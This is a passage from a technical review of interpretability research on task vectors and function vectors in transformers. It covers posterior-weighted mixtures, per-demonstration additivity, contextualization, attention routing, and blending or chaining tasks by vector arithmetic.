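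### Other ways to estimate the corners

If the triangle is a property of the hidden states, different methods should find the same corners. Yan and colleagues compared their averages with four alternatives in layer 3 of the Markov model:

| Method | Task labels | R² of the formula | Distance from posterior | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for each task | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.062 |
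| Discriminant analysis | Yes | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Principal components, given the token | No | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.063 |
| Principal components, pooled | No | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
| Random vectors | No | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.223 |

The discriminant analysis divides each coordinate of the averages by its standard deviation within a task. This barely rotates the vectors, so its agreement with the plain averages is unsurprising. The paper gives no steering error for this method but describes the result as the same. The two methods based on principal components are the clustering methods from the previous section, with and without the effect of the current token removed. They are a better test because they use task labels only to name the clusters.

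Pooling, which mixes the effects of task and token, does even worse in a model trained on 64 rarer tasks as well as the three main ones. In that model, the pooled method gave the most likely task the largest weight at only 51% of positions, compared with 99% when the method accounts for the current token and nearly 100% for the averages.

This agreement doesn't resolve the differences between estimators in pretrained models, because all the successful methods here estimate the centers of groups of ordinary hidden states. A vector trained for its effect on predictions need not lie at such a center.

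### What the theorem adds

Yan and colleagues also prove that if the hidden state follows the formula with exact posterior weights, two more transformer layers can bring the model's output as close as desired to the ideal Bayesian prediction.

The first added layer uses the lookup units from the previous section, one for each combination of task and token. With mixed weights, the unit for task A and symbol 6 computes

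max(0, [weight of task A] + [1 if the symbol is 6] − 1)

If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the current symbol is 6, the three units for symbol 6 give exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. All the others give 0, because a weight minus 1 is never positive. The units then add up the three tasks' predictions for the symbol after 6, weighted by these values. The second added layer takes approximate logarithms of the result, and the model's final step turns them back into probabilities.

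The theorem requires the condition on the task and token vectors that the lookup units rely on. It also requires a fixed linear map that removes μ(t) without changing these vectors, and a minimum probability for every possible next token. The construction has its own output map and omits the normalization that real transformers apply in each layer.

Attention does nothing in the two added layers, so the theorem covers only how the weights are used, not how earlier layers compute them from the context. It also doesn't show that trained models meet the conditions, so evidence about trained models has to come from the measured weights and the steering tests.

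### Belief states

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of uncertainty. They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and influences the tokens. The belief state at each position lists the probability of each possible unseen state, given the tokens so far.

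The possible belief states for a process called Mess3 form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a two-dimensional linear projection of the final hidden states that closely resembled this fractal. The match is unlikely to be accidental because the fractal has so much fine structure.

Each study makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. In the dice and Markov experiments, the task stays the same throughout a sequence, so the posterior soon puts nearly all its weight on one task, and most positions provide little evidence about intermediate weights. An unseen state that keeps changing can leave a model uncertain throughout the context, which provides many more intermediate beliefs to compare. However, Shai and colleagues fitted their projection to the true belief states. This shows that a linear map can recover the beliefs, but Yan and colleagues' method has less freedom to fit because it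 predicts the weights from task vectors estimated elsewhere in the sequence.

Shai and colleagues also found the beliefs in the final hidden states. This is consistent with the last Markov layers, where the posterior can still be read out even though the weighted average no longer describes the hidden state well. A linear readout of beliefs is therefore weaker evidence than additive separability.

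Yan and colleagues say their framework unifies this work with *Transformers learn factored representations*, a 2026 paper by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and others. They cite that paper as evidence that transformers use nearly perpendicular directions in their hidden states. The task and token parts would be easier to read separately if they were perpendicular, but the weighted-average formula doesn't require them to be.

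### How task vectors arise in training

The weighted average assumes that a model already has a vector for each task. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang and colleagues looked for such vectors in transformers trained from scratch on prompts with up to 63 input-output examples. In their main experiment, each prompt had its own linear function, drawn from a continuous range, so the model couldn't rely on memorizing a few tasks.

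In a model with three layers, researchers copied hidden states from the outputs in the prompt and injected them into prompts that contained only a query. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. Hidden states for different functions began to cluster after the second layer, though the clusters overlapped considerably.

Task vectors appeared only if the prompt began with a placeholder token and each output directly followed its input. The researchers could later inject the vector into the placeholder. When they put a separator between input and output, like the arrow in "hot → cold", they found no task encoding. They suspect that pretrained models use the meaning of the arrow as a cue to summarize the task. A separator has no such use in synthetic prompts where inputs and outputs always alternate.

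In several of the models, the task vector was clearest after about four examples, just before the model's ordinary predictions stopped improving, and dispersed as more examples were added. By contrast, Yan and colleagues found that hidden states approach a task vector as the context grows, but their models had only three tasks to recognize. A model that sees a new function in every prompt has no fixed set of task vectors to approach. The tests also differ, because injection works only if one position contains enough information to perform the task, while a direction can be present in a hidden state without being enough to perform it.

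Deeper models also had less distinct task vectors. In eight-layer models, injecting the task vector worked hardly better than guessing, even though the models performed the tasks well from examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model can solve the regression directly in one pass and relies less on a stored summary.

They could produce strong task vectors by changing the training objective. For each prompt, they added a second prediction loss:

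loss = error with the examples in the prompt + error on a new query with only the injected vector

The extra loss forces the hidden state at a chosen layer and position to contain enough information to answer a new query. In eight-layer models, injecting that state worked nearly as well as giving the full prompt, provided the chosen layer wasn't too early. The models also often did better on unfamiliar prompts, such as those whose rule changes partway through. The extra loss also improved ordinary in-context predictions on 768-token documents generated by hidden Markov processes. These results show that a transformer can compress a task into one vector when training rewards it, but not that ordinary training produces this compression.

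*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the development of task vectors into two parts. In encoding, the model separates its hidden states by task, and in decoding, it uses these separate states to run a different procedure for each task. In a small transformer, the two emerged together during training.

Han, Song and colleagues studied a model trained on a mixture of sparse linear regression tasks, in which only some of the inputs affect the output. They copied hidden states between runs and found that tasks whose hidden states clustered together shared a procedure. The model developed the best procedure for a task only once that task's hidden states had fully separated from those of other tasks.

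This suggests that a model must learn to separate two tasks before it can track the posterior between them, although neither group tested this. While the tasks share a cluster, the hidden state can't favor one over the other, so its weights can't follow the posterior.

Han and colleagues report the same joint emergence during the pretraining of OLMo-7B. They also tested their account in versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Better separation of the tasks in a model's hidden states predicted better performance from examples. Fine-tuning the earlier layers could improve both separation and performance more than fine-tuning the later layers. We would expect this if these models fail more often at identifying a task than at carrying it out, but changing the earlier layers also changes the input to every later layer.

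## Do the demonstrations in a prompt add up to its task vector?

In the coin example, no fixed vector could represent the effect of one more flip. But pretrained language models come fairly close to simple addition on short prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the function vector of a prompt with three to ten demonstrations is nearly a weighted sum of vectors for the individual demonstrations. However, the weights depend on the rest of the prompt, and the vectors also depend on it to a lesser degree.

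### Rebuilding a function vector from single demonstrations

The tests cover six pretrained models, three from Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three from Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion). The ten tasks include naming a country's capital and putting a verb into the past tense. Half of the tasks include some demonstrations that fit more than one rule. Wang and colleagues compute a separate function vector for each prompt by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads (20 in the smallest Gemma model, 70 in the largest) at the separator after the query. Todd and colleagues instead averaged each head's output over many prompts.

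Each per-example vector vᵢ comes from a run in which the final position can attend only to demonstration i and the query. The researchers fit one set of weights to the whole batch of prompts by ridge regression, minimizing

sum over prompts of ‖w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ − v(prompt)‖² + λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

This test is strict because a function vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, and with five demonstrations, five numbers have to reproduce all of them in every prompt.

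In Gemma 2 2B, the sum and the real function vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The average R² was at least 0.875, so the sum leaves up to an eighth of the variance unexplained on average. These figures also hold in a version of the model where the demonstrations can't attend to each other.

The missing eighth might be the part that matters for the task, so the researchers also injected the reconstructed vector into zero-shot prompts. With three and five demonstrations, the reconstructed vector recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy. The researchers searched for the best layer and strength for each vector, so this test checks the direction of the sum but not its length.

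Two control tests show how much of the fit is specific to a prompt. In one, the researchers shuffled the per-example vectors among the prompts in the batch, so a prompt's sum used vectors from other prompts. The fit got worse, but the cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85 and R² 0.70 to 0.80. In the other, the cosine fell to nearly zero after they rearranged the vectors' entries and flipped some signs, which preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

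Most of what the sum reproduces is therefore common to all prompts for a task, and the right demonstrations explain perhaps half of the rest. Some of that half may come from the query instead, because the final position can attend to the query when each per-example vector is formed, and shuffling the vectors swaps the queries too. A control that kept the query and replaced only the demonstrations would separate the two influences.

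Wang and colleagues also ran a preliminary check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two models. "Isolated" means that the demonstrations can't attend to each other, and the last two columns give the reconstructed vector's injection accuracy as a fraction of the real one's:

| Model | Task | R², intact | R², isolated | Effect, intact | Effect, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Capitals | 0.838 | 0.733 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
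| Gemma 2 2B | Past tense, ambiguous | 0.756 | 0.899 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Capitals | 0.694 | 0.830 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Past tense, ambiguous | 0.812 | 0.826 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The paper concludes that the linear structure is still clearly evident. The causal effect supports this, but the geometric evidence is weaker, because several of the R² values are no better than those often obtained with shuffled vectors in the main tests. The paper gives no shuffled results for 20 demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the fit is still specific to the prompt. The case with the lowest R² also has the highest recovered effect, which suggests that injection depends mainly on the part of the vector that all prompts for a task share. Even these 20-demonstration prompts are short, at about 80 tokens if each word is one token.

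### What attention makes automatic

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so some additivity is guaranteed. Suppose one head at the final position gives a score of 3 to the first demonstration, 5 to the second and 2 to the query. Dividing each score by the total gives attention weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

If the head can attend only to the first demonstration and the query, they get 3/5 and 2/5 of its attention. If it can attend only to the second demonstration and the query, they get 5/7 and 2/7. Multiplying the first result by 0.5 and the second by 0.7 gives the demonstrations their correct shares of 0.3 and 0.5, but the query gets 0.4 instead of 0.2 because both results contain it. Even here the sum isn't exact, but it is close when the query gets little of the head's attention.

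This calculation assumes that blocking attention leaves the scores unchanged, but Wang and colleagues point out that it generally changes them. The scores depend on the hidden state at the final position, and blocking attention in early layers changes that state in later ones. Scores can also differ between prompts and heads, but the fit allows only one weight per position across all of them. Empirically, a demonstration's contribution stays fairly stable when the final position attends only to it, and attention is regular enough for prompts to share weights.

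This regularity comes partly from the design of the prompts. On the ordinary tasks, every demonstration shows the same rule equally clearly, and attention depends mostly on position. On the ambiguous tasks, the clear demonstrations always occupy the same positions within a test, for example second and fourth out of five, so shared weights can favor them without depending on a prompt's content. If those positions varied between prompts, a single set of weights would probably fit worse. The paper's description of the weights as independent of the prompt is therefore too strong.

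### Averaging rather than accumulating

The phrase "add up" suggests that a prompt with more demonstrations has a longer task vector. Attention weights sum to one, however, so the result is closer to an average. Take three per-example vectors with two entries each, where the first entry encodes the rule and the second reflects the particular words:

v₁ = (4, 2), v₂ = (4, −2), v₃ = (4, 0)

With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the weighted average is (4, −0.2). The first entry, which encodes the rule, is as large as in each vector alone, and the effects of the words nearly cancel in the second. Plain addition would give (12, 0). A fourth demonstration of the same kind would barely change the weighted average but would raise the first entry of the plain sum to 16.

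The fitted weights look like those of an average. With five demonstrations in Gemma 2 2B, they total between 1.08 and 1.28, depending on the task and on whether the demonstrations can attend to each other. The total would be 1 for an average and 5 for plain addition. The paper calls the weights "normalized" without explaining how, so their total is only weak evidence. It is still consistent with the attention example, where the two weights, 0.5 and 0.7, total 1.2.

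Uninformative demonstrations weaken an average more than a plain sum. If v₃ were (0, 0), plain addition would give (8, 0), the same as without it. The weighted average would be (2, −0.2), half as strong as before, because v₃ gets half the weight. A model that averages therefore needs to give such demonstrations less weight.

Averaging also doesn't accumulate evidence. If one flip makes the first coin 80% likely, two such flips should make it 94% likely, but the average of two identical vectors is the same vector. This hardly matters for capitals, where one clear pair can identify the task. When each demonstration gives only weak evidence, the model has to combine that evidence before the average, after it, or through the weights.

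### How demonstrations affect each other

A model can combine evidence from several demonstrations before averaging because later demonstrations can attend to earlier ones. The blocking that produces a per-example vector doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to the final position. In an intact model, the hidden states at the fifth demonstration may already contain information from the first four, so v₅ may reflect all five demonstrations.

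This process is called contextualization. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) measured its importance in the pretrained model Gemma 2 2B. They tested which links between positions the model needs by cutting them. To cut a link, they replaced what the later position receives from the earlier one with activations from a prompt of random words in the same format.

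Their minimal version lets each output read its own input and lets the final position read the outputs and the query. It has no links between demonstrations. The researchers then added such links where they helped, mostly between neighboring inputs and neighboring outputs. With ten demonstrations, the accuracies were:

| Task | Full model | Without links between demonstrations | With selected links |
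|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | none needed |
| Past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalization | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Contextualization, meaning links between demonstrations, is nearly unnecessary for copying but essential for naming capital cities and for capitalizing words. Larger models don't always need it less, though Gemma 2 27B did on capitalization. Without the links, it scored 0.34 and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.16, while both full models scored 1.00.

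The links mostly carry information about what kind of word to expect, and sometimes about the rule itself. In the country-to-capital task, links between inputs carry the information that the inputs are countries. Replacing earlier countries with other countries did little harm, but replacing them with random words lowered accuracy, often because the model copied a word from the prompt. One of these links leads to the query, so part of the harm to performance on this task comes from a poorer representation of the query rather than from the task vector.

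In the full circuit, contextualization takes place mainly in the lower half of the layers. The final position then collects the results in the middle and upper layers, largely through function-vector heads. The information it collects from the outputs is about the task, not particular words. Accuracy stayed the same when Bakalova and colleagues replaced this information with information from different demonstrations of the same task. For most tasks, accuracy dropped sharply when the replacement came from pairs that had the right kinds of words but broke the rule, such as France with London. The exception was matching athletes to sports, which suggests that the model infers this task from the kinds of words alone.

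A harder test used verbs such as "put", whose present and past forms are identical, so the pair "put → put" fits both the past-tense rule and copying. With seven such pairs among ten demonstrations, the full model still scored 95%, but the version without links between demonstrations scored 56%. In most of its errors, that version copied the query.

There are two ways in which contextualization could resolve this ambiguity. The ambiguous pairs could take in information from the clear ones and come to represent the past tense too. Or the clear pairs could change in a way that lets them override the ambiguous ones. To find out, the researchers replaced what the final position reads from one group of pairs with activations from prompts that contained only ambiguous or only clear pairs. Accuracy before the replacement was 90%:

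| Pairs replaced | Activations from all-ambiguous prompts | Activations from all-clear prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pairs | 90% | 94% |
| Clear pairs | 2% | 46% |

The 46% is the most informative result. The replacements are valid past-tense demonstrations, but they come from prompts without ambiguous pairs, and they fail to override the ambiguity about half the time. A clear pair evidently works better when the model has processed it alongside ambiguous ones. This experiment can't show why, because it replaced both the information that attracts attention and the information that attention transfers.

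### Attention to the clear demonstrations

An attention head keeps these two kinds of information separate. Each earlier position has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which determines what the head copies from it. The head scores each key against a query vector at the final position. (Despite its name, the query vector is not the query at the end of the prompt, though it may contain information about it.)

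Wang and colleagues studied attention in prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for each clear one. Function-vector heads tended to attend more to the clear demonstrations, even when the demonstrations couldn't attend to each other. Replacing the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with those of clear ones removed this difference, so it comes from the keys.

Contextualization makes the preference much stronger. In one test on ambiguous past tenses, three of the ten demonstrations were clear. These three received 32% of the attention to demonstrations when the researchers isolated them all, and 61% in the intact model. An even split would give them 30%, so there was hardly any preference without contextualization. With it, a clear demonstration got on average between three and four times as much attention as an ambiguous one.

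On ordinary tasks, contextualization has almost the opposite effect. Function-vector heads attend more to recent demonstrations, and with ten demonstrations, contextualization usually shifts some of this attention to earlier ones. Attention stays spread nearly evenly across the demonstrations.

The fitted weights change in a similar way. These are for five demonstrations in Gemma 2 2B, with the clear ones in second and fourth place on the ambiguous task:

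| Task | Demonstrations | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals | Intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | Isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

On the ambiguous task, the share of the two clear demonstrations rises from 46% to 77% of the total. But the weights differ from attention, which can't be negative. On the capitals task, attention in the intact model is spread almost evenly, while the second demonstration has about twice the weight of the first or the last. This may be because contextualized vectors overlap. If v₂ and v₃ are nearly the same, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the sum, so the fit can't determine the weights precisely. The paper's table lists the same five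 weights for two different tasks, one intact and one isolated, which looks like a copying error.

Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this preference. They analyze a simplified one-layer model with two possible tasks and prove that its best solution gives ambiguous demonstrations no attention if the prompt also contains a clear one. In this solution, all clear demonstrations of a task produce the same vector, so any attention to an ambiguous one would pull the average away from that vector. The theorem explains why the preference is useful, but not how contextualization strengthens it, because demonstrations in this model can't attend to each other.

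In a different account of in-context learning, attention heads attend to the demonstrations most similar to the query. Bakalova and colleagues found little sign of this on their five ordinary tasks, where replacing the keys or the query vectors with those from other prompts for the same task barely changed accuracy. On ambiguous tasks, Wang and colleagues computed the query vector from prompts in which they had replaced either the demonstrations or the query. Replacing the query mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations, while replacing the demonstrations shifted attention from the clear ones to the ambiguous ones. The main exception was capitalization, where the query determined which demonstrations the heads attended to most.

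### Routing or content

Contextualization could improve a function vector by changing how much attention each demonstration gets (routing) or what the heads copy from it (content). Wang and colleagues separate the two with a two-by-two test. They take the queries and keys from either the intact model or the one with isolated demonstrations, and independently take the values from either one. For each of the four combinations, they inject the resulting function vector and measure the model's accuracy on zero-shot prompts.

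Suppose (with invented numbers) that accuracy is 0.40 when neither part is contextualized, 0.60 when only the routing is, 0.45 when only the content is, and 0.70 when both are. Contextualizing the routing adds 0.20 if done first and 0.25 if done second, for an average of 0.225. Contextualizing the content adds 0.05 if done first and 0.10 if done second, for an average of 0.075. The averages sum to the full gain of 0.30. Averaging over both orders avoids having to choose one.

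The researchers count a contribution if it is at least 0.05. Across all combinations of model, task, number of demonstrations and arrangement, the results were:

| Prompts | Routing only | Content only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 | 5 | 12 | 48 | 90 |
| Ambiguous | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 | 180 |

On ambiguous prompts, contextualized routing helped in 146 of 180 settings and contextualized content in 56. On ordinary prompts, neither helped in more than half of the settings. This result need not conflict with the large drop on capitals when Bakalova and colleagues cut the links between demonstrations. They measured the accuracy of the whole model, including its representation of the query, while the two-by-two test measures only how well the function vector works in another prompt.

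The evidence for routing is strong because the result holds in all six models, although the 180 settings share models and tasks, so they are far from independent. The role of content varies much more between models. It helped in 22 of 30 ambiguous settings in Gemma 2 9B, but only 3 of 30 in Gemma 2 27B and 1 of 30 in Llama 3.1 8B. In some settings, contextualized content made the function vector worse.

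Contextualized content changes the direction of the vector only moderately. With the routing held fixed, function vectors computed with and without contextualized content, each averaged over prompts, had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.75 to 0.98. On ordinary tasks, the similarity fell as demonstrations increased from three to ten. If this trend continues, vectors from isolated demonstrations would be a poorer substitute in longer prompts.

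Routing also can't resolve every kind of ambiguity. All the ambiguous prompts in these tests contain some demonstrations that identify the task on their own, so giving those more weight is enough. That wouldn't be enough for the doubling example ("2 → 4" and "3 → 6"), where neither pair identifies the task on its own. The model would have to change the content of at least one pair, or combine the evidence after the heads have read both. The experiments don't include a task of this kind, so they don't show whether the sum would still fit.

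### Computing the parts of a prompt separately

The sum can be linear in form even though its weights depend on the whole prompt. If one head gives part i of a prompt a total score of Sᵢ, and its output is zᵢ when it reads only that part, then its output for the whole prompt is

z = (S₁z₁ + S₂z₂ + … + Sₙzₙ) / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

Here the query counts as a separate part. If two parts score 6 and 2, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Adding a third part that scores 8 changes those weights to 0.375 and 0.125, even if z₁ and z₂ stay the same. The formula is linear in the outputs, but each part's weight depends on the scores of the other parts in the prompt.

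*Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) similarly concludes that the effect of demonstrations is not a single fixed shift. It splits their effect on a head's output into three terms: information the head retrieves from the demonstrations, reduced attention to other positions, and changes in the information at those positions.

If separation changed neither the scores nor the outputs, a researcher could process the parts separately, store each part's total score and output for every head, and use these to combine the outputs exactly. Contextualization breaks this condition because a clear demonstration gets a different key when ambiguous ones come before it. Storing only one function vector per part also loses the scores, so the researcher has to choose the weights some other way.

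The I2CL method, introduced in *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024), computes a vector for each demonstration independently and averages them, so their order makes no difference. Averaging should work best on ordinary tasks, where attention across demonstrations is already nearly even. With three clear demonstrations and seven ambiguous ones, it would give the clear ones 30% of the total weight, about half of what the intact model gives them.

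*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) uses the model itself to combine information from separate groups of demonstrations. It computes a state vector for each group, inserts these vectors at the separators of another prompt, and extracts a combined vector from that prompt. The model can therefore give the groups different weights, but it can't change how it processed the demonstrations within each group.

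A model can also process the parts separately but let the query attend to all of them at once. The parts are still scored together, but none is processed in the context of the others. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (2024) found that ordinary pretrained models perform significantly worse when this is done naively, and that the query's attention is spread unusually widely. *APE* (2025) makes the attention more like that of normal reading, without further training, by giving the parts a shared prefix and adjusting how sharply attention concentrates.

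When a prompt has very many demonstrations, it may matter little whether distant ones can attend to each other. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested pretrained models with up to thousands of demonstrations, mostly on classification, in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. The models performed nearly as well as with full attention when each demonstration could attend only to nearby text and the final example could attend to everything.

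Nearby demonstrations still need varied labels. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 demonstrations by label, so that neighbors usually shared a label, accuracy in one model fell by 25.7 percentage points. They infer that contextualizing demonstrations with others that have different labels is important, but works only over fairly short distances. This suggests dividing a long prompt into groups with mixed labels rather than into single demonstrations. It doesn't justify adding precomputed function vectors with fixed weights, because the final example in these experiments could still attend selectively to any of the demonstrations.

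## Can vectors for different tasks be added together?

In the previous section, all the demonstrations in a prompt belonged to one task. If half of them translated words into French and half named capitals, averaging their vectors would mix the two tasks. Researchers have made such mixtures by combining demonstrations in a prompt and by adding separately extracted vectors. Whether a mixture counts as a success depends on what a sum of two tasks should do.

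### Blending and chaining

For the query "Poland", the French translation task gives "Pologne" and the capital task gives "Warsaw". A model that blends the tasks gives either answer, each with some probability. A model that chains them applies one task to the result of the other, so it finds "Warsaw" and translates it as "Varsovie".

The result of chaining two tasks usually depends on which comes first. Adding ten to 5 and then doubling gives 30, while doubling first gives 20, but v(add ten) + v(double) is the same vector in both cases. A sum can therefore chain two tasks only if later layers supply the order or the order makes no difference.

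The two outcomes also require almost the same vector. An equal-weight blend is ½v(French) + ½v(capital), which has the same direction as the sum and half its length. The direction therefore can't determine whether the model says "Pologne" half the time or "Varsovie" every time.

A model could also reach "Varsovie" without first finding the capital and then translating it. Suppose the French vector raises the score of every French word by 3, and the capital vector raises the score of every name for Warsaw, in any language, by 3. If all scores start out equal, "Varsovie" gains 6 while "Pologne" and "Warsaw" gain 3 each, which gives "Varsovie" about 91% of the probability shared by the three. The tasks act as two constraints on one answer. This can't work for the arithmetic example, because 30 is neither 5 plus 10 nor twice 5, so neither vector would raise its score.

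### Prompts that mix several tasks

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, studied blending in the pretrained models GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. Each prompt contained 20 demonstrations per task in random order, followed by a query that fitted all the tasks. In one set of tasks, the model could name a country's capital, name its continent or capitalize the country's name. The other sets involved writing a sum in digits or in one of three languages, copying or adding two numbers, and giving a word's first or last letter in upper or lower case.

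In all four sets, every model gave a noticeable median probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks. But the probabilities didn't closely match the mix of demonstrations. For "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, although each task made up a quarter of the demonstrations. GPT-3.5 gave capitals a much higher probability than the answers to the other two country tasks, and all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word.

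These probabilities describe what the model might say, but any one answer follows a single task. Xiong and colleagues note that once the model produces the first token, it tends to continue with that token's task.

The paper also describes the models as composing tasks, since a model can add two numbers and give the result in French. But the prompts include demonstrations such as "33 + 13 → quarante-six", which show the combined task directly. The model is therefore blending four tasks it has seen, and the experiment doesn't test whether it can combine addition and translation when each is demonstrated separately.

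A model can blend tasks without being trained on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model (86 million parameters) from scratch on prompts that each demonstrated one task, such as copying the second or the sixth of eight characters. When they mixed demonstrations of these two tasks equally in a prompt, the model gave each task's answer a probability of about one half. As they varied the mix, the probabilities roughly followed the proportions.

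This behavior differs from the posterior-weighted mixtures that Yan and colleagues found in their small transformers. An observer who assumes that a single task produced the whole prompt, with occasional errors, soon becomes nearly certain of the majority task. With the two coins from that section, 12 heads and 8 tails make the first coin 99.6% likely. A model that gives the majority task only 60% is either treating the demonstrations as a sample from several tasks or averaging them.

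Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can blend in this way. In their construction, separate attention heads carry out the tasks in parallel, and the model checks which task reproduces each demonstration's output. It then weights each task's answer by the share of demonstrations that the task matches. The construction mixes finished answers and doesn't depend on adding task vectors.

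Larger models seem to handle mixed tasks better. The researchers tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 60 demonstrations that mixed six tasks on two-digit numbers. Larger models generally ranked more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs, and their output probabilities more closely matched the proportions of tasks in the demonstrations.

### Mixing vectors instead of demonstrations

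Xiong and colleagues used the pretrained Llama 3 8B to test whether blending involves task vectors. For each task, they ran 100 prompts, each with 60 demonstrations of that task, and averaged the hidden states at the last equals sign. A copying prompt has about 360 tokens if each number and symbol is one token. They chose the layer where injecting the average worked best. This was layer 14 for copying and adding numbers, and layer 19 for translating numbers into French, German or Italian.

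They then extracted vectors from prompts with mixed demonstrations in the same way and plotted all the vectors along two axes. Vectors from prompts with two tasks fell roughly on the line between those tasks' vectors, and an equal mix of all three fell near the center. The plotting method picks axes that separate groups of vectors well. Mixed vectors could still differ from the single-task vectors in the thousands of other dimensions, so the plot doesn't show that a mixed vector is an average of the single-task vectors.

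The injection experiment is more direct. For the tasks of copying the first or the second number, the researchers computed

v(λ) = λ v(copy first) + (1 − λ) v(copy second)

and used it to replace the hidden state at the equals sign of a prompt with only a query. They measured the average output probabilities over 100 queries for each value of λ, then compared them with the probabilities from prompts in which a share λ of the demonstrations copied the first number.

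The combined vectors produced blends, but the probabilities followed λ less closely than they followed the mix of demonstrations, and irrelevant outputs became more likely. For German and Italian, irrelevant outputs took up a large share of the probability, although the two correct translations were usually the top two answers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a weighted average of task vectors is enough to produce blending but doesn't fully explain it.

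The gap has at least two possible explanations. Hidden states from mixed prompts may contain information that the average of two single-task vectors lacks. Or the later layers may attend to the demonstrations again, which they can do in a mixed prompt but not after injection into a bare query. Injecting a vector extracted from a mixed prompt into the same bare query would distinguish between these explanations, because it removes the demonstrations but keeps whatever the mixed hidden state contained.

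### Chaining a selection with a transformation

Todd and colleagues tested a simple kind of chain with their list tasks, in which the model selects an item and then transforms it. Their formula for naming the capital of the last item was:

v(last, capital) ≈ v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

This is the same two-by-two test for an interaction as before, with selection and transformation in place of task and token. The formula is exact only if switching from "first" to "last" has the same effect for copying as for naming capitals. The weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to one, so anything all the vectors share, such as the prompt format, counts once, whereas it would count twice in a plain sum of two vectors.

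They compared the constructed vector with the function vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task. These are some of the accuracies, which include queries that the model gets wrong even with demonstrations:

| Task on the last item | Model | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Constructed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Name the capital | Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
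| Name the capital | Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Translate into French | GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Translate into French | Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Translate into French | Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Put into the past tense | GPT-J | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Put into the past tense | Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Put into the past tense | Llama 2 70B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

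Vector arithmetic works surprisingly often for making a model perform a combined task. Across eight tasks and three models, the vector constructed this way did at least as well as the extracted one in 20 of 24 cases.

If the additive formula were exact, the two vectors would be identical and would give the same accuracy. GPT-J's 0.60 against 0.15 on capitals and Llama 2 13B's 0.37 against 0.73 are therefore both evidence against exact additivity, even though the first looks like a success and the second like a failure. The best support for additivity comes from Llama 2 70B, where the two accuracies differ by at most 0.08 on each of the eight tasks.

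The French results provide little evidence about whether task vectors can be added. Even the extracted vector recovers only a small part of Llama 2 70B's performance with demonstrations, so there is hardly any effect for vector arithmetic to reproduce. A single vector may not be enough for this task.

List tasks also avoid the problem of order. The model can select and transform in either order, because the capital of the last country is also the last item in the list of capitals. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work because different mechanisms select a word and transform it. If so, sums may not work as well for two transformations, such as finding an antonym and then translating it.

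### Does the model compute the intermediate result?

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied chains of this harder kind without adding any vectors. They gave pretrained models ten demonstrations of a combined task g(f(x)), such as translating a word's antonym into French ("excessive" → "insufficient" → "insuffisant").

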